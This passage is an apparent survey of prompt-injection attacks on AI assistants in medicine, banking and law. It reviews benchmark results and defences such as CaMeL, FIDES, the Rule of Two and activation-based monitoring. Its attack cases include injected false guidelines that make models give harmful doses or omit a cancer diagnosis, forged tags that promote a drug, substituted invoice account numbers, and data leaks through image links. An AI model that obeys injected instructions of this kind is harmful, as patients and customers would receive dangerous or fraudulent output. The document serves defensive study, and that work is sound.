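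The success rate over 15 attempts is higher than the rate for one. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *q*, at least one of *n* would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. OpenAI's internal rate of 0.21 per cent would then become 3.1 per cent after 15 attempts, still well below Gray Swan's result. This comparison is rough because real attempts are not independent and the two tests use different attacks. For a bank or clinic, the rate over repeated attempts is more useful, because a stranger can usually send a second email or payment as easily as the first.

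Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which preceded Astra, said that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside Gray Swan benchmark. The company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was much weaker. Persistent attackers got through more than half the time, according to VentureBeat's report on that model's system card. Progress in 2026 has therefore been fast. OpenAI has since published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so these figures do not describe either company's newest model.

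Many published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks were a fixed set from contests that ended before Astra's release, so Astra may be more vulnerable to a determined attacker than the results suggest.

The system cards also measure a different failure from the one Sakib and colleagues studied. Gray Swan counts harmful actions, including data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised transactions. A model can learn to refuse a web page's instruction to send money abroad, because the user never asked for that. Training a model to reject a false statement about a patient's treatment is harder when the statement appears in a letter the user has asked it to rely on.

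### A medical benchmark with two measures of harm

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) measured medical harm directly in *MPIB*. Their Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark has 9,697 items covering explanations of medical topics, doses, emergency triage and the use of research evidence. Most contain no attack. These are 2,734 ordinary medical questions and 5,737 borderline ones with vague symptoms or missing details. The other 1,226 contain an injection, 644 in the user's question and 582 in a retrieved document such as a false guideline update.

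A language model acting as judge rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The benchmark reports two rates, both counted over all the attacks:

- attack success rate, the share of answers rated 2 or more
- clinical harm event rate, the share of answers rated 3 or more, which Lee, Jang and Choi treat as severe harm

Suppose ten attacks produce answers rated 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Six are rated 2 or more, so the attack success rate is 60 per cent. Two are rated 3 or more, so the severe-harm rate is 20 per cent. A defence that turned two of the 2s into 1s would cut the attack success rate to 40 per cent without preventing any severe harm. A second defence that turned the 3 and the 4 into 2s would leave the attack success rate at 60 per cent but reduce the severe-harm rate to zero. A hospital should prefer the second defence, even though the first does better on attack success rate,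 the usual measure.

Lee, Jang and Choi tested 13 open models with no added defence and with each of four defences. The first strengthened the system prompt by telling the model to prioritise its standing instructions over retrieved text. The second used a small language model to rewrite the user's question without the injected commands, and the third used the same small model to clean the retrieved documents. The fourth combined rewriting and cleaning. The table gives the average of the 13 models' rates.

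| Defence | Injection in question: rated 2+ | Injection in question: rated 3+ | Injection in document: rated 2+ | Injection in document: rated 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 80% | 66% | 28% |
| Stronger system prompt | 88% | 80% | 65% | 27% |
| Question rewritten | 85% | 69% | 71% | 26% |
| Documents cleaned | 89% | 80% | 66% | 25% |
| Both combined | 87% | 73% | 64% | 24% |

Rewriting the question helped most against injections in the question itself. It cut severe harm by 11 percentage points but overall attack success by only about 3, so it mostly made bad answers less dangerous. Even so, no model's severe-harm rate against these injections fell below 50.7 per cent. On average, no defence made much difference against injections in documents.

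The averages combine some results that went in opposite directions. The stronger system prompt cut severe harm from injected documents from 7.8 to 1.6 per cent in Qwen-2.5-72B. But when the injection was in the question, the same defence raised severe harm in Llama-3.1-8B from 76.1 to 86.6 per cent. The combined defence cut severe harm from injected documents in Meditron-70B, a medical model, from 53.1 to 37.5 per cent, but the model's wrongful refusals of ordinary medical questions rose from 16.0 to 33.6 per cent. An operator would have to test a defence with the exact model it plans to use.

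Injections in documents caused severe harm much less often than injections in questions. This may mean that models give retrieved text less authority, but the benchmark cannot establish that because the two groups differ in more than the position of the injection. Lee, Jang and Choi built the document group from exam questions about patients and the question group from questions about research papers.

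### How far to trust the benchmark's rates

The models, which include Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, are old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a leading commercial model. The defences were also modest. Lee, Jang and Choi say the defences that use the small model are diagnostic tools, unsuitable for protecting a real product. The results are therefore poor evidence of what a well-funded company could achieve now.

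The researchers set aside only about a tenth of the benchmark's items for testing. They report 8,515 ratings of answers to attacks, which works out at 131 attacks for each combination of model and defence. The printed percentages are consistent with 67 injections in questions and 64 in documents. One answer therefore changes a rate by about 1.5 points, and Qwen-2.5-72B's improvement from 7.8 to 1.6 per cent was a drop from five severe answers to one.

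A larger problem is that software could not read 27 per cent of the judge's ratings because they did not follow the required format. Lee, Jang and Choi counted these as the worst case, which is cautious for a safety test but could greatly inflate the rates. The results imply about 4,400 cases of severe harm across all the models and defences. If every unreadable rating counted as severe, about 2,300 of those cases, or roughly half, were unreadable ratings. The researchers also analysed the readable ratings separately, but their main rates include the unreadable ones.

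The judge's readable ratings are also uncertain. Two doctors who scored 300 answers agreed 97.3 per cent of the time on whether an answer was severely harmful, which shows that doctors can apply the scale consistently but does not test the judge against them. Other language models that rated the answers to injected documents agreed with the main judge on severe harm in only 75.0 to 78.5 per cent of cases.

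Every document test also assumes that the assistant has already retrieved the poisoned document. The rate is a conditional probability:

P(harm from the document) = P(document is retrieved) × P(harm | document is retrieved)

If a false guideline turned up in one search in 100, a severe-harm rate of 28 per cent when it appeared would equal 0.28 per cent across all searches. An attacker can try to make the guideline turn up more often by writing about a common topic, and an operator can reduce how often it does by controlling who may add documents.

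Sakib and colleagues later ran all 582 document attacks on their newer models with a different judge. Without a defence, the judge rated 26.5 per cent of the answers from MDAgents with Qwen at 2 or more, and 33.3 per cent with Llama. Both rates are well below 53.1 per cent, the lowest rate among the original 13 models without a defence. The judge and the set of items also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to better models alone. PromptArmor flagged none of these documents, because they contain persuasive text rather than instructions.

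### Checking claims against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues took models that had followed an injected passage, showed them the passage again with the patient's findings, and asked only whether the findings supported it. The models rejected the passage in 84 to 89 per cent of cases. They had enough medical knowledge to reject it but did not apply that knowledge while answering the original question.

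They built a defence on this result. After the system gives its decision, a small model sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model determines whether any judgement supports the decision. If none does, the decision stands. Otherwise, a checker compares each judgement with the findings, software removes the judgements that the findings don't support, and the system decides again from what remains.

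This follows the division between findings and judgements in a SOAP note and avoids having to decide whether a sentence looks like an attack. A genuine order to stop a drug can stay if the findings justify it.

The defence reduced the success rate of attacks on the exam cases to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent. It lowered accuracy on clean cases by less than one percentage point and cost about $2 per 1,000 records. On MPIB's document attacks, it cut the share of answers rated 2 or more from 26.5 to 14.1 per cent for MDAgents with Qwen, and the rate of severe harm from 10.0 to 2.1 per cent for MDAgents with Llama.

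Attackers who adapted to the defence still succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 54 to 84 per cent with no defence. The defence helps, but the remaining success rate is too high for a hospital to consider safe.

The checker can also delete true information that it cannot confirm. The system answered 37 per cent of one set of hard questions correctly by itself, and 83 per cent when the record included a true expert note. With the defence running, accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The loss is greatest on difficult cases, where a clinician most needs the specialist's opinion.

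When attacks are rare, this defence can also cause more errors than it prevents. On clean records, it made 0.2 per cent of correct answers wrong. MDAgents with Qwen answers about 89 per cent of cases correctly, so the defence would spoil about 1,800 answers in a million records. If 100 of those records contained an injection, it would prevent about 20 successful attacks. On these figures, the defence would prevent more errors than it caused only if more than roughly one record in 120 contained an injection. A hospital might accept it at a lower injection rate, because an error chosen by an attacker could be much worse than an accidental one. Even so, it makes more sense to run this check on documents from doubtful sources than on every record.

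The method accepts the findings as given. If an injection altered a potassium result or invented a symptom, the checker would use the false finding as evidence, so the hospital would have to verify the value with the laboratory. Sakib and colleagues also used short exam cases, whereas real records are longer and often contain contradictions.

### Reading the model's internal state

In November 2026, Hauke and colleagues looked for signs of an injection in the model's processing. As a model produces each token, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. They used a second model, which other researchers had trained for this purpose, to describe these numbers in words. A judge then read the description but not the patient's record or the injection, so the injected text could not directly influence the judge.

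Researchers tested the open model Gemma-3-27B on 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images. Some injections made the model leave out diagnoses, and others made it quietly recommend a particular blood-pressure drug. The researchers delivered each kind either as a fake hospital style guide or with forged role tags. They compared what the judge detected from the model's internal state with what it detected from the answer alone.

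| Aim and form of injection | Letters: internal state | Letters: answer | Images: internal state | Images: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, style guide | 98% | 4% | 95% | 21% |
| Omit diagnoses, forged tags | 90% | 2% | 79% | 32% |
| Promote a drug, style guide | 78% | 24% | 95% | 53% |
| Promote a drug, forged tags | 14% | 0% | 79% | 21% |

The method was very good at detecting omissions, which leave nothing suspicious in the answer. In one case, the model gave general reassurance instead of a summary that should have named a kidney cancer. The answer read naturally, but the description of the model's internal state mentioned a positive, reassuring style and the absence of further concerns.

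The judge performed worst on the most effective attack. When forged tags in a letter promoted the drug, the model recommended it in all 50 cases, and the judge detected only seven. With Llama-3.3-70B, the judge could not distinguish cases under the same attack from clean ones, flagging 12 per cent of each. It still detected omissions easily in Llama, at rates of 98 and 100 per cent.

Hauke and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as near zero, but they had too few clean cases to establish that. In Gemma, the judge wrongly flagged one clean letter in 50 in each of the two tasks. A rate of 2 per cent would mean about 20,000 false alarms in a million messages, and with a sample of 50, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The judge's instructions also described the general kinds of attack in the study, so the results may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

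This check takes a lot of computation because the second model has to describe the internal state for every token of the answer. It also requires access to the first model's internal activity. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has that access, but one that rents a commercial model over the internet normally does not and would have to rely on the provider to do the monitoring.

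## Limiting what the assistant is permitted to do

The strongest models now resist almost every injection in their developers' tests, but a persistent attacker still sometimes gets through. Operators should therefore plan for cases where the model follows an attacker's instructions. Permission design enforces limits in ordinary software outside the model, where persuasive wording has no effect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the strict aim that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

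### Giving the assistant less access

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its current task needs. A bank assistant that answers questions about spending needs access to one customer's transactions, but not to other customers' accounts, password settings or a tool that sends money. If its access is limited this way, an attacker who takes over the assistant can reach only that customer's transactions.

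An assistant should also have no more rights than the person using it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks a company's booking assistant for a table and then asks whether a friend has any bookings that week. If the assistant searches the calendar with a company-wide account, only the model's judgement protects the friend's privacy. The calendar software blocks the search if the assistant uses the user's own account. Limiting the assistant to that account stops users from reaching each other's data, but an injection in a hotel description still gains the rights of whoever asked the assistant to read the description. The NCSC's David C therefore recommends dropping the assistant's privileges to those of the author of the text it is reading.

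Read-only tools can fetch a record but not change it, so an attacker cannot use them to alter a dose or delete an email. They can still leak data. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) explains that a model can write private information into a web address, and that displaying an image from that address sends the information to whoever runs the site. A tool that fetches web pages can send data out in the same way. An operator can limit that tool, and the links and images in answers, to approved sites.

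Some assistants can work from a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot might only be able to show the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes to the customer without passing back through the model. An injection can cause a wrong choice, but only among actions that the customer could already take. However, the chatbot cannot help with requests its developers did not foresee. Utah similarly limits Doctronic's system to a list of drugs whose prescriptions it can renew.

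Other tasks need more freedom, so software has to check each action as the model proposes it. A rule might allow a transfer only if the customer has saved the payee and the amount is below a limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared two systems of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants carry out everyday tasks while reading text that may contain injections. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, the systems completed just under 60 per cent of the banking tasks and 87 to 89 per cent of the office tasks.

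### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test of whether an assistant has too much power. Within one session, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties:

- it reads untrusted text
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, the assistant should not act alone. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs some other reliable check.

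A law firm's assistant that reads the other side's filings and can open the firm's client files already has two of the properties, so it may draft emails but should not send them. Meta also allows an assistant's permissions to change partway through a session. The firm's assistant could research a question on the open web without access to client files, then lose its outside connection before it opens them. It should not get the connection back in that session, because text from the web is still in the model's input and could contain instructions to send the files to someone.

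Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. An assistant can satisfy the rule and still have far more access than it needs. The law firm's assistant would satisfy it even if it could open every client's files when a lawyer had asked about only one case.

### Planning before reading

An ordinary assistant chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, so any document it reads can change what it does next. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, and software permits only those actions.

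Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read today's calendar and email the result to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

An operator can also keep documents from affecting each other. A company that screens job applications could give each CV to a separate model that has no tools and returns only fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary software would then rank the candidates. A hidden instruction could inflate the score of the CV that contains it but not lower a rival's score.

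Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023 for tasks that need both untrusted text and powerful tools. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model receives only this name and requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. Both the email and its summary might contain an injection, but the privileged model, which has the tools, receives neither.

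Willison thought this solution was "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The pattern also treats everything in the user's message as trusted, including text the user copied from elsewhere.

CaMeL's developers later found another weakness. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's email address is in the notes of their last meeting. The privileged model plans correctly, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document to the attacker.

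### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps the two models and also records where each value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
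2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter rejects anything that does not have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is already on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

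The attacker's address would pass step 3 but not step 5. CaMeL does not rely on detecting injections, so rewording the attack does not help.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks data by source. Each value *x* has a label saying whether it is trusted and a set R(*x*) of the people who may read it. If the system makes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

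R(*z*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

so only someone who may read both sources may read the result. If a doctor and a nurse may read a letter, and the doctor and the patient may read a laboratory report, a summary of both may go only to the doctor.

FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt more easily than a system that writes its whole plan in advance. If its planner read untrusted text, it would lose permission to take consequential actions. FIDES therefore stores that text in a variable, and a model without tools extracts only values of a fixed type, such as a date.

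With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Costa and colleagues also turned off the policy checks to measure the effect of hiding text from the planner, and FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than the basic planner.

### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

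AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, of which 40 involve office work, 21 messaging, 20 travel and 16 banking. It also has 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to a particular account. A defence that refused every task would block all the attacks, so the number of completed tasks matters as much as the attack success rate.

CaMeL blocks almost every attack, but estimates of how many tasks it can still complete differ widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put the original system's completion rate at 67 per cent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which still chooses actions as it goes, completed 59 of them but did not stop every attack.

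In a test reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 completed 86 of the 97 tasks without CaMeL. The difference between 86 and 29 overstates how much CaMeL reduces task completion, because the two tests used different set-ups. Peters-Gill and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running five models with and without CaMeL on another benchmark of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. These runs did not use any security policies, which would probably have lowered the rate further.

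The banking tasks show how much the policies matter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports three runs of each of the 16 tasks, so each figure in the table is the number of completions out of 48 attempts. Randori is a rival assistant that the same researchers built.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 (67%) | 34 (71%) |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 (38%) | 18 (38%) |
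| Randori, policies on | 36 (75%) | 31 (65%) |

Turning on the policies cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. Even with the policies off, CaMeL separates the two models and plans before reading, so the top row does not describe an unprotected assistant.

Planning first already defeats most of the banking attacks. The 16 tasks and nine attacks make 144 pairs, and in 97 of them the attacker needs an action that the user's request would not normally produce. If a customer asks only for a summary of recent payments, for example, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. In the other 47 pairs, the plan may include the action the attacker needs, and changing the recipient could be enough.

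CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished when its policies were on, but a few attacks got through when they were off, including two that should have been impossible once the plan was set. In those two cases, the user had asked the assistant to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever actions the file named, so the file's author controlled the tools even though the plan was set.

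The policies block legitimate tasks in banking because some customers do want the assistant to act on a document. A rule against sending money to an account number found in a file stops fraud, but it also stops customers from paying bills this way. Randori lets its planner decide, before it reads anything, which untrusted values the task may treat as trusted. This makes some of these tasks possible again but also brings back some of the risk.

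### Paying an invoice

Suppose a customer tells a bank's assistant, "Pay the invoice from Harlow Plumbing in my documents." The customer has paid Harlow before, so the bank has Harlow's account number on file.

The planning model receives only this sentence and the list of tools. Its plan is to find the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, check both, ask the customer to confirm, and make one payment. Nobody can use the invoice to add a second payment or change the customer's password, because the planning model never receives the invoice.

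Software opens the invoice and passes it to a model that has no tools. This model returns an amount, $480, and an account number. Software checks that the amount is a positive number and that the account number has the right length and check digits, then labels both values as coming from the invoice.

Now suppose a criminal has tampered with the invoice, either by adding an injection that tells the model to return a different account number or by replacing the printed number. In both cases, the model returns the number of a real account that the criminal controls, and that number passes the format check. If the criminal replaced the printed number, the model made no mistake, because it copied the number printed on the invoice.

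The payee check catches the fraud. Software compares the extracted number with the one on file for Harlow and stops the payment because they differ. The software must not update the number on file from the invoice, or the next fraudulent invoice would pass.

If the customer has never paid Harlow, the bank has no saved account number to compare with the one on the invoice. The confirmation screen then has to show the full account number, the name of the account holder if the bank can look it up, and a warning that the account number came from the invoice. The customer can call Harlow to check the account number, using a phone number from somewhere other than the invoice.

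| What the criminal tries | First check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| Adding a second payment | The plan, which has only one payment |
| Putting a sentence in place of the account number | The format check |
| Substituting a real account for a payee on file | The payee check |
| Substituting a real account for a new payee | The customer |
| Raising $480 to $48,000 | The payment limit |
| Raising $480 to $840, below a limit of $1,000 | The customer |

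A safer design would have the model choose which of the customer's saved payees sent the invoice. Software would then supply the account number on file, so the model would not need to extract it. *The LLMbda Calculus* recommends fixed sets of options because a choice among *n* options gives an attacker control over at most log₂ *n* bits of information, which is three bits for eight saved payees. The criminal might send the customer's money to the wrong saved payee, such as the electricity company, but could not add a new account.

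Across three models, Randori failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. CaMeL's developers consider this kind of attack outside their system's scope. Source tracking can show that an account number came from a file, but not whether the file's contents can be trusted.

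### Assistants that delegate or use a screen

A bank or hospital may use several agents that pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole group. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, a workplace messaging service. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an injection. The coordinator's planning model never reads the injection, and the summary remains labelled as untrusted.

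The coordinator then puts the summary in a message to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the injection and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. Every agent has followed CaMeL's rules, but the label disappeared when the text moved from one agent to the next.

The remedy gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. An interpreter keeps tool output out of the instruction channel, and the data keeps its labels as it moves. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. With separate channels, none of 4,745 attempts succeeded. Separating the channels lowered completion on the benchmark of professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less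 than one point for the two strongest models. The attacks were not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

Some agents operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, which could suit a hospital with old software. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plans have to cover whatever might appear there. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

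A fixed plan leaves these agents open to another attack. Plans for using the web often include a step to close any cookie notice that appears. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent could click it and land on a malicious site. The plan already allowed the click, so the attacker only had to deceive the model that read the screen.

### Flexibility and upkeep

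Planning everything in advance works badly when each step depends on the last result. On a benchmark in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks in three settings (GitHub, daily life and shopping) because its planner could not map out the whole task beforehand. Much clinical work is hard to plan for the same reason. A doctor often chooses the next test after seeing the result of the previous one, and a plan that covered every possible result would be enormous. Renewing a prescription or paying a bill is easier to plan.

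CaMeL also requires someone to write a policy for each tool, stating where data may go and which sources it may come from. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. They suggest sharing common rules among tools and asking for confirmation only when an action is risky. Otherwise, a cautious policy produces many approval requests, which people tend to approve without reading.

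The software that enforces the policies can have faults too. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's interpreter lost the untrusted label when a program inserted an untrusted value into a sentence. A programmer can fix such a fault permanently, which is an advantage over trying to train unwanted behavior out of a model, but someone has to find the fault first. The paper also presents its own interpreter, verified with a proof-checking language.

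Published accounts of these designs in regulated work are rare. SC Media's *Why regulated industries need architectural defenses against prompt injection* describes a LexisNexis system that helps lawyers comply with US securities rules. The system can search only a fixed collection of more than 16 million company filings. It also keeps each client's data separate, which matters because it may serve law firms on opposite sides of a deal. An injected instruction cannot make it search the web or read a rival firm's documents.

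The article relies on the company's own description and gives no results from attacks. The documents in a fixed collection can also be untrustworthy, since companies write their own filings and could hide an instruction in one to mislead a competitor's lawyers. These limits would restrict what the instruction could do but would not remove it from the model's input.

### A trial in a medical application

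Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured the effect of tighter permissions in a medical application that writes reports on hospital visits. The redesign followed TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the consultancy Gartner. Kearns used invented patient records and five small, inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. It built its input from copies of records held in the user's browser, so the database's access controls no longer protected them. It also reused one conversation for all users, and an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

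The redesign divided the work among four agents. One chose which of the others to use and saw no patient data, one found the patient's record, one compared chest X-rays, and one wrote the report. Software on the server built each agent's input, blocked any tool not on that agent's list, and started fresh for every request. A filter also screened the text of each visit.

Kearns generated 800 reports without attacks and made 500 attacks, using 20 scenarios for each of three routes:

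| Route of the injection | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Record retrieved from the X-ray collection | 31% | 10% |
| Free-text field in the patient's visit | 42% | 25% |
| Request altered on its way from the browser | 59% | Not possible |

The last route disappeared because the redesigned application no longer accepts that part of the input from the browser. When there was no attack, the share of accurate reports also rose, from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent.

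Grouping the first two routes by the attacker's goal gives a clearer view of what the limits did.

| Goal of the injection | Attacks on each design | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40% | 0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 13% | 4% |
| Change the COVID-19 finding, from a retrieved record | 50 | 48% | 20% |
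| Change the COVID-19 finding, from a free-text field | 30 | 77% | 73% |

The redesign prevented seven tool attacks that had worked before. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call but software blocked it, which is direct evidence that a limit outside the model can stop an attack even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. The number of attacks that disclosed patient records fell from seven to zero.

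The agent that wrote the report had to read the clinical notes and state a COVID-19 finding, so an injection in the notes could change the diagnosis without using any forbidden tool or record. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed this finding or its stated probability. Two attacks that imitated a physician's note worked on every model under both designs.

The extra agents added between 5 and 72 seconds to the median time for a report. The cost of a report rose by no more than 20 per cent for four of the models, and by 51 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano on COVID-19 reports.

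Kearns compared a complete redesign with an unusually insecure original, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. The logs link the filter or the tool lists to at most 12 of the 43 attacks that stopped working. One person wrote and scored the attacks, and grouped them by goal after seeing the results. Each attack ran only once on each model and design. The difference between the tool attacks and the attacks on the diagnosis is still large and is what one would expect from how permissions work.

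### When the harm is in the answer

Meta says the Rule of Two is not meant to prevent misinformation in an assistant's replies. A bank assistant that can read a customer's payments but cannot send anything satisfies the rule, yet it could still show the customer the false login request that Blue41 demonstrated at Bunq. The dual-model pattern does not prevent this either. It keeps the injection away from the model with the tools, but the customer still reads a summary written by the quarantined model, which is exposed to the injection.

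An operator can reduce the problem by having software other than the language model supply the most important facts. Kearns proposes that the application copy the result of its X-ray classifier, which does not read text, into the report after the language model has finished. Injected notes could then not change that result, although they could still affect the sentences around it. Kearns has not tested this.

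Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a stricter design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The model only finds the relevant passages in the official leaflet, and software displays them word for word, so nobody can make the chatbot invent a dose. But an injection in the question could still make the model skip the warning about who should not take the drug, and the patient would see genuine text without that crucial warning.

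## Checking the answer and asking a person to approve it

Permission limits do little to control what an answer tells its reader. An operator can still stop a manipulated answer after the model writes it and before anyone relies on it. Software can compare parts of the answer with information that the injected text could not alter. A doctor, lawyer or bank employee usually has to check the rest by reading the draft before approving it.

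### Links and images

Checks on links mainly prevent data theft through web addresses that contain private text. Microsoft (2025) used ordinary software to block this route for images after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported it, and then blocked certain untrusted links too. Microsoft prefers fixed rules like these where possible, because they guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

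OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why allowing only links to approved sites is not enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a link can start at an approved address and end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. OpenAI's agents instead open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact address in public. An address containing a customer's account number is very unlikely to be in the crawler's index. If the crawler has not found an address, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning. In some cases OpenAI also shows the user the exact information that would be sent and asks for confirmation.

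A public web address can still belong to a fake bank, and OpenAI does not present the check as protection against misleading pages. A bank can use a narrower rule that allows links only to its own pages, since its assistant rarely needs to link to anything else. The same rule could cover telephone numbers, which a link filter would miss in a case like Bunq's.

### Doses, templates and citations

For medical answers, software can extract each drug and dose and use a drug database to check them against the patient's age, conditions and other medicines. In the scenarios that Lee and colleagues tested, this check would flag meperidine for a patient taking an antidepressant that is dangerous to combine with it, and thalidomide for a pregnant patient, if the record listed the antidepressant and the pregnancy.

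The tripled OxyContin dose is harder to catch. Thirty milligrams every 12 hours is too much for someone new to opioids, but doctors prescribe it to patients who have built up tolerance, so a check against a maximum dose would pass it. Only a check that used the patient's prescription history would catch it. Red ginseng for diabetes might also pass a dose check, because the harm comes from replacing proper treatment.

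Some statements need fixed wording, such as the disclosure of a loan's interest rate or the warning on a medicine. Software can insert the approved text and fill in the rate from the bank's product database, so an injection cannot change either. But the model might choose the wrong text, or add a sentence telling the customer that the stated rate does not apply to them.

Software can easily confirm that a cited record exists, belongs to this patient and contains the quoted words. Deciding whether the record supports a paraphrase takes judgement, either from a person or from a second model, which the same injected text could influence.

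In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how informative this judgement is. Their assistant, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians judged that only 60.6 per cent of the cited sources supported CORA's answer. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the paper's percentages imply the following counts.

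| Physicians' majority view | CORA correct | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| No source supports the answer | 25 | 13 |

A rule that held back unsupported answers would have stopped 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but also 25 correct ones. The wrong answers were ordinary errors. The rule could do worse against an attacker, because a forged guideline in the document store does support the false answer that cites it.

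| Check | A manipulated answer it catches | A manipulated answer it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved links and telephone numbers | A login request that leads to a fake bank | False advice with no link or number |
| Drug database | A drug that interacts with a recorded medicine | A supplement offered in place of treatment |
| Fixed template | An altered interest rate | A misleading sentence beside the template |
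| Citation check | A quotation missing from the cited record | A false claim quoted accurately from a forged guideline |

All four checks examine what the answer contains, so they miss what it leaves out. A hospital could add a completeness check to list every coded diagnosis in the patient's record that the summary doesn't mention. This would catch an omitted kidney cancer diagnosis if someone had coded it, but not a finding that appears only in a letter.

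### Clinicians shown wrong advice

Problems that the software misses reach a human reviewer, who may be inclined to agree with the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as a tripled dose, while an error of omission is missing a problem that the software did not point out, such as a tumour absent from a report.

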